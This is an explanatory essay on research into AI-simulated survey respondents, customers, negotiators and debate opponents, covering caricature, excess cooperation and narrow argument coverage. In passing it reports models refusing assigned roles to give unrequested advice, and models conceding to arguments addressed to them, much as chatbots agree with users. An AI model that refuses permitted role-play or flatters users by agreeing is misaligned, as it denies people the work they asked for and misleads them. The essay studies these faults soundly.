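Suppose 70% of a town's shop owners oppose closing the high street to cars, 70% oppose a new cycle lane, and the two opinions are independent. Then 49% of owners oppose both plans, 9% oppose neither, and 42% oppose only one. A model could instead produce 100 simulated owners, of whom 70 oppose both plans and 30 oppose neither. This would match both 70% figures but leave out the owners with mixed views, who are probably the ones the council has the best chance of winning over.

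Current models tend to exaggerate how consistently ideological people are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real respondents to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged are consistently ideological, but almost all of the simulated respondents were.

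OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, did worst on every measure. Its simulated partisans varied less than half as much as real members of the same party. The researchers tested it on only one survey, and it answered all the questions in a single response while the other models answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, these results don't suggest that the problem goes away as models improve.

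In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts, including personal values, about each of 14,000 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 28 countries. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the respondent had already answered. The researchers also used a regression on the human answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile.

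| Correlation of answers with | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| The actual person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The models' answers matched the profiles more closely than real people's answers did. The profile explained about 70% of the variation in each model's answers, compared with 19% of the variation in people's. The models' answers were also a poor guide to how the person described had answered. The regression used the same 31 facts and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual answers, so the models made worse use of the description than an ordinary statistical method.

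Typical personas don't always exaggerate the differences between people. Gemini roughly doubled the real differences between profiles in trust in other people, but both models shrank differences in political interest to less than a third of their real size.

### Measuring caricature

A simulated opponent mostly produces prose rather than numerical survey answers. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure caricature in open-ended text. It defines a caricature as text that exaggerates a person's or group's distinguishing features, making them easier to recognise, at the expense of a real response to the topic. For example, when writing about computers and electronics, GPT-4 stayed on topic as "a person" but wrote mostly about identity as "a nonbinary person".

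Their method has two steps. In the first, a classifier tries to tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". If it can't, the text isn't a caricature. In the second, the researchers collect text from the persona on no particular topic, and text on the topic from nobody in particular. The words that distinguish these two collections define a scale running from the topic to the persona, and the tested text gets a score:

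exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here *s*, *t* and *p* are the positions on the scale of the tested text, the topic-only text and the persona-only text. A score of 0 means the tested text reads like anyone's answer to the question, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona talking about itself. If *t* is −0.2, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas in simulated forum posts and interviews. The conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated in both settings, as were the nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern personas. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. A user would therefore get less caricature by asking a simulated shop owner about deliveries before 10 a.m. than by asking about transport in general.

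The model wrote all the comparison texts, so the score doesn't measure how far GPT-4's simulated conservatives differ from real ones. A low score also doesn't rule out stereotypes, since the simulated women scored low even though one was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner, which fits the stereotype of women as homemakers.

### Imitating real people on X

Kang and colleagues recommended specifying a speaker with samples of the person's own speech. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tried a similar approach with 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts as the real users had. In one condition, a model received only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). In the other, it received the username,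 the biography and 30 of the user's past posts. A classifier labelled every reply as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral.

The past posts made the imitations much more consistent. When DeepSeek played Republican users, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with the number alone and 95% with the posts. But when it played politically neutral users, the posts reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. About 48% of real users' replies took neither side, compared with under 8% of the larger DeepSeek model's replies when it had their posts. With only the number, 54% of the larger model's replies took neither side, which is close to the real share, though they weren't necessarily for the same users whose real replies were neutral.

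The imitations also exaggerated the markers of partisanship. Among pro-Democrat replies, about one in eight by real users contained an emoji and one in 27 contained a hashtag, while about half of the larger Mistral model's replies contained an emoji and about half contained a hashtag. Roughly 5% of the real users' replies were toxic by an automated measure, and the Gemini models exceeded that rate once they had seen the posts. One user had answered a pro-Biden post by warning its author against voting for him. The smallest Google model, imitating this user, matched the tone but mistook which side the author was on, beginning "Exactly!" and going on to denounce the radical left.

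Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration. They report that it affected right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but they give few numbers for the difference, and their own counts partly conflict with this. The larger DeepSeek model, when given past posts, wrote roughly three times as many pro-Democrat replies as the humans did (2,468 versus 782) and slightly fewer pro-Republican ones (1,130 versus 1,234). *CoMPosT* found that GPT-4 exaggerated conservatives, which gives some support to the claim that right-leaning users are exaggerated more, but I would treat it as unsettled.

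The models were given only posts from a collection about the election, so the people who wrote them seemed to talk about nothing else. The researchers accept that a fuller posting history might have given different results. Someone who prompts a model with a councillor's speeches should probably include those on routine matters such as bin collection.

### Taking a persona apart

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tried to find out which statements in a persona cause exaggeration. They built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey in which people rate parties and public figures from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love", and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". The persona also stated the respondent's party and 2020 vote. The researchers first removed the love and hate statements, then also the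 party, and finally also the vote. Every version kept the respondent's demographics, ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and hobbies, and the issues they thought most important. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, and three other models behaved similarly.

With everything included, the personas rated their own party above the other by 15 points more than the real respondents did. Removing the love and hate statements reduced the gap to the size found among real respondents, but it made almost no difference to how the personas described each other's character. Every Democratic persona still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Those judgements softened only when the party label was also removed, as did the personas' refusal to follow anyone from the other party on social media.

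No version matched real people on every measure. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46% of Democratic personas and 22% of Republican ones would follow someone from the other side. The closest real figures are 33% and 20%, from Twitter users in 2012 who followed politicians and so were probably more partisan than most. But with those statements removed, the gap in party ratings was smaller than the real one.

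The researchers then let 500 personas post, share and follow one another on a simulated platform. Full personas formed almost no ties across party lines. Editing the public biographies that the personas saw of one another changed little, but editing the private descriptions moved the network towards integration. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to every persona did not reduce the political division.

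Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas exaggerate because a survey records where people stand but not how much they care. Once the answers are in a prompt, the model treats each one as an instruction that always applies. For example, a woman who ticks "Democrat" once every four years is simulated as someone who considers her party whenever she decides whom to follow.

### Members of the European Parliament

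Politicians should be easier to simulate, because party decides most of their votes. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models predict 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. Each prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, party and European group, followed by anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and, for each type of vote, penalises both failing to predict it when it occurred and predicting it when it didn't. Always predicting "for" would have scored 0.666.

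The simulated parties were only slightly more united than the real ones, so the personas exaggerated party discipline very little. However, the model predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions, and it did worst on the far left and far right. Abstaining often lets members avoid choosing between their national party and their European group when the two disagree, and a one-line description of each doesn't include that pressure. With no persona, the same Llama model voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, which suggests that the personas only partly removed its default tendency to vote in favour.

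To check whether the debates were pushing the predictions towards "for", Kreutner and colleagues had the Llama model rewrite each speech to take the opposite stance, using only information from the original. Volunteers checked one rewritten speech per proposal and agreed that 43 of the 47 had changed sides. When the personas read these speeches instead of the real ones, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.753 (both without written reasoning before the vote). Personas from centrist groups voted much as before, but those from groups at the edges of the political spectrum voted against far more often. The researchers think this suggests that models are less able to hold views that differ from their defaults, though they note that differences in the speeches' length or style could have contributed.

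Rewriting a speech to argue the opposite side doesn't reveal what its opponents believe. Reversing a speech in favour of banning products made with forced labour could yield one that promoted forced labour as the economically responsible option, which Aikin and Casey would call a hollow man. A real opponent of the ban would more plausibly complain about the paperwork or say that existing rules are enough. The models also justified votes with plausible reasoning full of true details from a politician's life, but in support of positions the politician hadn't taken, so convincing detail is poor evidence of fidelity.

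### Why it happens

One possible cause of exaggeration is stereotyped training text. Nudo and colleagues argue that slogans and party labels strongly predict the words around them, so a model trained to predict text learns to give them too much weight. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that simulated partisans already differed from human ones before reading any briefing, and suggests that a persona and a question may be enough to trigger a partisan stereotype. How developers build a model also matters. Given the same profiles, the Gemma model that Bang and colleagues tested was much more rigid than a Qwen model of similar size. The difference could come from the training text, the post-training or something else.

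Another possible explanation is that prompts name too few traits, but this alone explains less than one might expect, since Suchecki and Florès supplied 31 facts per person and still got types rather than individuals. Their models' answers depended heavily on whichever facts were closest in meaning to the question. For example, how much a person valued following rules accounted for 67% of the variation that the profile could explain in GPT-5-mini's answers about whether children should learn obedience. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the answers became more alike, and the most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%.

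*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personalities closer to human norms. Both findings may be right, because a model taking a personality test has no party line to default to, whereas 30 posts about an election add a lot of detail that all supports the same side.

Saying that personas vary too little within groups is partly just describing the problem. But researchers can supply the missing variation by hand, and this has produced the most promising remedy so far.

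### What helps

Bang and colleagues randomly assigned each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six basic values, and departures from its party. A prompt might describe the persona as somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people who share their general politics. Less engaged personas received more departures. The researchers then adjusted the model's answer probabilities to make each persona more consistent. They compared this method with the usual remedies, after correcting all of them to match each party's known averages on one survey. In the table, 1 is the human level.

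| Persona | Qwen: correlation of unrelated issues | Qwen: consistency when asked twice | Gemma: correlation of unrelated issues | Gemma: consistency when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| Profile, more random sampling | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| Life story added | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.95 | 0.98 |
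| Profile, made consistent | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.08 | 1.07 |
| Stated departures, made consistent | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.24 |

On Qwen, the common remedies seem to fix the correlations, but they do it by making the personas erratic. Those personas switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked again, while real respondents switched on 8% after ten days. An opponent who objects to the closure in one run and welcomes it in the next is less useful and no more realistic. On Gemma, the same remedies barely helped. Stated departures did well on both models, but their results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed, and a plain instruction to hold mixed views did better there after the correction for party averages.

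Changing the form of the prompt may help too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) recommends presenting the persona through an interview, which can reduce stereotyped answers and increase diversity. Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from real interviews, since people mostly bring up what matters to them, but they haven't tested this.

Random departures from the party line make a simulated crowd more realistic, which is what a town needs to rehearse a public meeting. But they don't show where a particular councillor disagrees with her party. A user preparing to face her has to find that out and put it in the prompt, and should include "You hate the council" only if she does hate it.

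## Whether simulated opponents hold their ground

A prompt can tell a model that a councillor hates the council without specifying how she responds when the user answers her. In a rehearsal, her responses matter as much as her views, and the model can get them wrong by refusing the role, playing it too mildly or conceding too soon.

Suppose a tenant asks a model to play her landlord's lawyer. A real lawyer would demand the unpaid rent, but the model might refuse the role and give her legal advice instead, as models typically did when Lu and colleagues asked them to play lawyers. It might also play the role too mildly and keep asking what arrangement would suit everyone, while a real lawyer would set a deadline, keep quiet about facts that help the tenant, and perhaps stop returning her calls. Or it might concede too soon, giving way to her first good argument, when a real lawyer might privately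 accept the argument and still give up nothing until she offered something in return.

### Playing selfish characters

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of leading models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, people who are flawed but good, egoists (who put themselves first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm), and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the story. The researchers used the actor framing to separate bad acting from refusal, so the results show how well models play such characters rather than how often they refuse.

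Another model then read each performance, listed every place where it departed from the character's traits, and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

Here *D* is the total severity of all lapses, *M* is the severity of the worst one, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term is a small bonus for longer performances, because they leave more room for mistakes. An egoist who speaks six times, with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

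Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The largest drop, 0.43, comes when characters become self-serving, and malice lowers the score by only another 0.09. The larger drop isn't huge, since one extra point of severity lowers a score by at least 0.5. Speaking three fewer times lowers it by 0.45, so differences in how much the characters talk could account for some of the drop. But nearly every model showed it, and neither rewording the prompt nor letting the model reason first removed it.

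This matters to anyone preparing to face a negotiator or a litigant. Few such opponents are villains, but nearly all look after their own interests. They hide the price they would accept, exploit badly drafted clauses, and hold back anything the other side might pay for. The egoists are their closest match in the benchmark.

In one scene that shows this weakness, a scheming fairy queen wants to get into the tower of a king who trusts nobody. GLM-4.6, the model that scored highest on villains, wrote a wary battle of wits in which neither character gained much advantage. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults, and the queen gave away the location of a key in exchange for almost nothing. A negotiator played this way would be easy to beat, even if unpleasant to face.

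### Simulated and real customers

Developers often test AI customer-service agents on simulated customers, whose behavior can be compared with that of real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, to the same AI agent.

The simulators were more polite and less accusatory than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% of people's turns, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. When things went badly, people wrote comments like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to suggest trying something else. The simulators also gave their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. *TRACER* (2026) lists the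 same faults, too much information and too much cooperation, among the reasons judges recognised simulated customers as machines.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A user who rehearses a complaint or a negotiation against a simulator probably also does better than they would against a person.

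The people in that study were acting too, and someone paid to ask for a refund can't decide it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used real decisions, drawn from conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom went on to pay. At several points in each of 374 conversations, a Claude model read the exchange so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

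Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Parents weighed up a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Simulated parents were especially likely to show interest after a sales pitch, weighing up a purchase in 75% of their messages, compared with 45% for real parents. These last two figures include both buyers and non-buyers.

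Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This nearly restored the non-buyers' resistance, but it made the eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model had learned how to act disengaged but not who should act that way, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

That seems too harsh. Suppose that at some point in the conversation, half of the parents would say they were busy and leave, and the other half would ask the price and buy. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, because nothing so far shows which kind of parent it is simulating. It would seem too keen compared with the parents who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought. Chen found this pattern after changing the prompt. The firmer result is that the simulator was too keen on average before the change and about right afterwards.

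Other attempts to correct a model's behavior with a prompt have gone less well. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates customer personas. They kept the versions whose customers behaved most like real ones and varied as much as real ones do. The resulting personas contained instructions about conduct, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering one question at a time. Sixteen annotators judged these customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. Asking a model for ten varied personas had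 worked much less well. On one set of retail tasks, a classifier trained to recognise human conduct gave those personas an average probability of 0.29 of being human, compared with 0.11 for the standard simulator and 0.78 for the rewritten program's personas.

The benefit carried over to real people. An agent trained partly on the evolved customers completed 36.4% of its tasks with live users, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only on standard ones. But these customers, though difficult, aren't opponents, because they want a refund and get it when the agent succeeds. A simulator could learn to withhold an order number realistically and still give in when its interests conflict with the other party's, as in a dispute with a landlord.

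### Whether models change their minds when people do

To test whether a model concedes at the right moment, researchers need to know when the real person conceded. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum, where one reply in each pair had persuaded the post's author and the other hadn't. Eight models played the author and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

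The models misjudged about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best. Some models conceded far too easily and others too rarely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had not persuaded the real author, while GLM-4.7 rejected about six in ten of those that had.

All eight models accepted fewer replies when the prompt asked them to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer. Gemini now accepted only about 17% of the failed replies, but it also rejected about three quarters of the successful ones, so it made just as many mistakes as before. The researchers suggest that models tend to accommodate arguments addressed to them directly, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users. Someone who has won over a simulated opponent could therefore ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the real person would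 have been convinced. If the answers differ, the simulated opponent may have conceded more because of the role-play than because of the argument.

Models and people also found different replies persuasive. People were more open to new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Models gave more weight to expertise and personal experience, and less to purely emotional appeals, although only about 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone. The posters had asked people to argue with them. A councillor defending her record hasn't, so she would presumably concede less often.

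Simulated people may also conform to a group more than real people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models stand in for 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated their belief in a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The researchers gave the models each person's demographics and personality scores, along with the same ratings from others. On average, the models changed their answers more than the people had. For 11 of the 12 models, the changes also followed the group's opinion more closely, and in eight cases the difference was statistically significant. Bigger models weren't consistently better, though the largest had 120 billion parameters and the study included no closed models.

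When the newest models simulate users, they can push back more often than real people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back on 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back on 27.1% of each. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements much as people did, but they pushed back on 43% and 50% of the challenges. Of the five models, only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 was milder than the real users.

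Luna's reactions depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, which another model judged. The table shows how often the user pushed back.

| What the assistant did | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed a mistaken belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

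In the last row, Luna often argues against the belief it is supposed to hold. For example, one real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The assistant agreed, and the user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, instead explained why the argument fails.

Huang instructed Luna to rely only on what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On a smaller sample, Luna then pushed back on 41% of the assistant's endorsements of mistaken beliefs, down from 57%, but it disputed mistaken challenges almost as often as before. The model used to judge who was right comes from the same family as Luna, so what counts as mistaken partly depends on that family's standards. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, Luna still pushed back about twice as often on mistaken challenges as on correct ones.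 Real users did too, though they pushed back less often overall.

An opponent like Luna is useful for testing an argument, because it attacks errors that most real people would let pass. It is less useful for rehearsing a public meeting. If a resident wrongly believes that the street closure will double ambulance times and a neighbour agrees with him, he won't abandon the belief, but a model playing the resident may correct them both.

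### Witnesses under questioning

A witness in a lawsuit has to hold out against someone who is trying to make them give way. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built WitnessSim, a simulator for lawyers to practise depositions, the sworn questioning before a trial.

WitnessSim doesn't leave the witness's temper to the language model. It keeps six numbers between 0 and 1, for composure, knowledge, agreeableness, verbosity, rigidity and performance, and ordinary code updates them after every question. The code counts aggressive phrases to get a pressure score *p*, measures how close the question comes to topics that are sensitive for the witness, *s*, and checks whether the question is leading. It then calculates

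stress = 0.5p + 0.3s + 0.2L

where *L* is 1 for a leading question and 0 otherwise. A leading question with a pressure of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.5 produces a stress of 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65. Stress lowers the witness's composure, and pressure makes the witness less cooperative and more rigid. When the questioning eases, the numbers drift back to their starting values. The language model receives the current numbers and writes the answer to match.

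The researchers based 300 simulated witnesses on transcripts from American opioid litigation. When pressed directly to accept personal blame, 297 of the 300 cooperative witnesses stayed in character and avoided a full admission. None accepted all five premises in a series that grew increasingly accusatory. Combative witnesses eventually gave a substantive answer 97.7% of the time, and nearly always remained hostile while giving it.

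Three lawyers then compared short extracts of real and simulated testimony without knowing which was which. An associate found the simulated answers more plausible in 15 of 50 cases and the real ones in 10. A senior litigator favored the simulated answers in 16 of 49 cases and the real ones in 14. In the remaining cases, they declared a tie or rejected both answers. But a senior arbitration counsel who had helped to develop legal simulations picked the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases and never preferred the simulated version, which suggests that people who know what to look for can still tell the two apart.

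Over longer stretches, the simulated witnesses also differed from real ones. Their moods changed more smoothly and within a narrower range, by an exploratory measure of emotion. The tests of resistance had no human comparison. Evasive witnesses started out evasive but eventually gave a direct answer in 93% of the tests, so a lawyer who has practised on them may be unprepared for a real witness who never gives one.

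### Strong opinions and soft conduct

Simulated partisans hold more extreme and more consistent opinions than real ones, while simulated customers are too accommodating. These faults have different causes. The prompt supplies the opinions, and Michailidis and colleagues suggested that a model treats each one as an instruction that always applies. Conduct depends on what the other person has just said, which most prompts don't cover. From "You oppose the closure", the model can work out how to answer a question about the closure, but not whether to meet the offer of a delivery window with thanks, a counter-demand or silence, so it falls back on its usual habits. Claude's fairy queen had both faults, as she was more openly hostile and more generous than the character should be.

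Chen attributes these habits to post-training, which rewards a model for being responsive and moving the conversation forward. On this account, the model was trained on many helpful replies and very few examples of people stalling or going silent, so hesitation is the closest it can get to unwillingness. The explanation is plausible, but Chen didn't compare models with and without post-training.

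Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' poor portrayals of villains. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th out of 18. However, Qwen3-Max came last, and its score fell further between flawed characters and egoists than Claude's did. The results for individual traits don't fit the explanation neatly either. Models lost many points on manipulative, selfish and cruel characters, but also on loyal ones. The average penalty was 3.43 for loyal paragons and 3.33 for cruel villains, and safety training doesn't obviously explain why a model would play loyal characters badly.

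In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one of each pair with post-training and one without. They tested how well the models predicted decisions rather than dialogue, using more than 10,000 human choices in bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds. The versions without post-training predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. The post-trained versions did better in one-shot games and in the first round of the longer ones.

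Shapira and colleagues think that post-training draws a model's predictions towards what a sensible player ought to do. This works well until the players have a history, after which people return favours and take revenge. The result is good evidence that post-training makes models worse at anticipating how people react to each other, and it would help explain why a simulated opponent can make a convincing opening statement and then respond badly to the reply. But Luna's habit of correcting its own side looks more like being too sensible than being too soft.

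Further training on real people's messages can repair some of the damage. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model that had only been told to play a user didn't measurably improve the assistant, which won 51% of comparisons against the original. When the same model had first learned from real users' messages, the assistant trained against it won 58%. On a separate benchmark, persona descriptions closed part of the gap, but using a larger model to play the user didn't help, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of ability. But the four models specialised in imitating people that Zhou and colleagues tested scored well below the best general-purpose models, which the researchers attribute to the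 specialised models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions.

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can use the prompt to specify how an opponent behaves as well as what he thinks. The landlord's lawyer needs a minimum sum he will accept, something he wants in return for each concession, and a point at which he stops replying. The tenant can also decide beforehand which offers would make him concede and tell the model when she has made one, so that the decision isn't left to the model. WitnessSim likewise doesn't let the model decide its witnesses' composure.

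## Arguments that human writers make and models leave out

A simulated opponent that holds its position is still poor preparation if it never raises the objection that the real opponent will raise. In the street-closure example, which used invented numbers, the model missed half of the residents' objections. To measure coverage on real disputes, researchers need many people and several models to answer the same question.

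Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, assembled such a collection. They took 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature in which editors invited several writers to answer one question, and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the Boston Review. They left out questions whose answers would change within about a year. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, in three conditions:

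- *Plain*: the model saw only the question and answered it several times, each time afresh.
- *Variety*: the model wrote as many essays as there had been human writers, all in one response, with instructions to vary the stance, central claim and supporting arguments as much as possible.
- *Position*: the model received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote as that person.

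### Counting distinct arguments

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to a one-sentence main argument and a list of supporting points. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. The model's judgments of whether a pair matched agreed with each researcher's 93% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

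An argument is unique if nobody else in the same group made a matching one. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. Suppose a group contains *n* arguments and one of them has *d* matches. If that argument is in a random sample of *m*, the chance that none of its matches is in the sample too is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments in the group.

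For example, suppose a group has five arguments, only two of which match each other, and each sample contains three. When one of the matching arguments is in the sample, two of the other four fill the remaining places, which can happen in six ways. Three of those ways leave out its match, so the chance that it has no match in the sample is 3/6, or ½. The other three arguments never have a match, so the group's unique rate is (½ + ½ + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 80%.

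### One answer from five models

In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' plain ones. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. In the Times debates, 77% of the models' plain arguments matched at least one human writer's, but the five models mostly produced the same one.

The 3.4% figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because the researchers compared one representative argument from each model's repeated answers and left out the variation among those answers. Still, a user who asks five companies' models for their usual answer will nearly always get the same argument more than once.

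One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows some of the arguments and who made them.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, plain (of 5) | Models, variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change in the 19th century began the obsession and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
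| Hygiene standards differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigid control of suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, more than a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The obsession with sterility isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans' hygiene is dangerously inconsistent between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

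This is partly due to the wording of the question. According to ArtsJournal's *Why Are Americans Obsessed With Germs?*, the Times also asked, "What makes us so eager to be clean?" The writers who discussed advertising and religion were answering that part, while all five models addressed whether Americans should relax and proposed a compromise.

Models also compromised more often than people in the 97 debates with two clear sides, where 63.4% of the models' plain essays took a strong stance for or against, compared with 76.1% of human essays. The size of this gap is uncertain because a model labeled the essays, and a researcher who checked 20 of them agreed with only 14 of the labels.

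### Asking for variety and pooling models

Models gave much more varied answers when told to vary them. The share of unique main arguments within one model's set rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. By this measure, DeepSeek's answers were about as varied as the human writers' and Gemini's were more varied.

Coverage of the human arguments didn't increase as much as variety did. Gemini was far more varied than Claude, but its varied essays covered only slightly more of the distinct human arguments (55% compared with 50%). These were the highest and lowest figures among the five models. Depending on the model, between 48% and 60% of the varied arguments matched a human one, and none of the invited writers had made the rest.

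Pooling all five models' varied essays raised coverage to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Together these figures imply that about four in five of the distinct human arguments came from a single writer. The pool had roughly 27 essays per debate, compared with five in the human set. Even so, in the debate over whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, none of the models' essays suggested raising the entrance fee, which one of the four human writers had proposed. The models tended to give broad, direct answers and miss narrower proposals and specific examples. They also did better on debates with two sides (79.0%) than on open-ended ones (69.7%).

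Other studies suggest that adding more models would bring diminishing gains. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covered more than 70 models, found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared the meaning of answers from 18 models on a scale where 0 is as far apart as answers picked at random across all the questions, and 1 is as close as two answers by the same model to the same question. Answers by different models to the same question scored 0.905. Such measures respond to topic as well as opinion, so two opposite views of a street closure could also count as close. The gain from about half to three quarters in the Times debates shows that pooling models can still be worthwhile.

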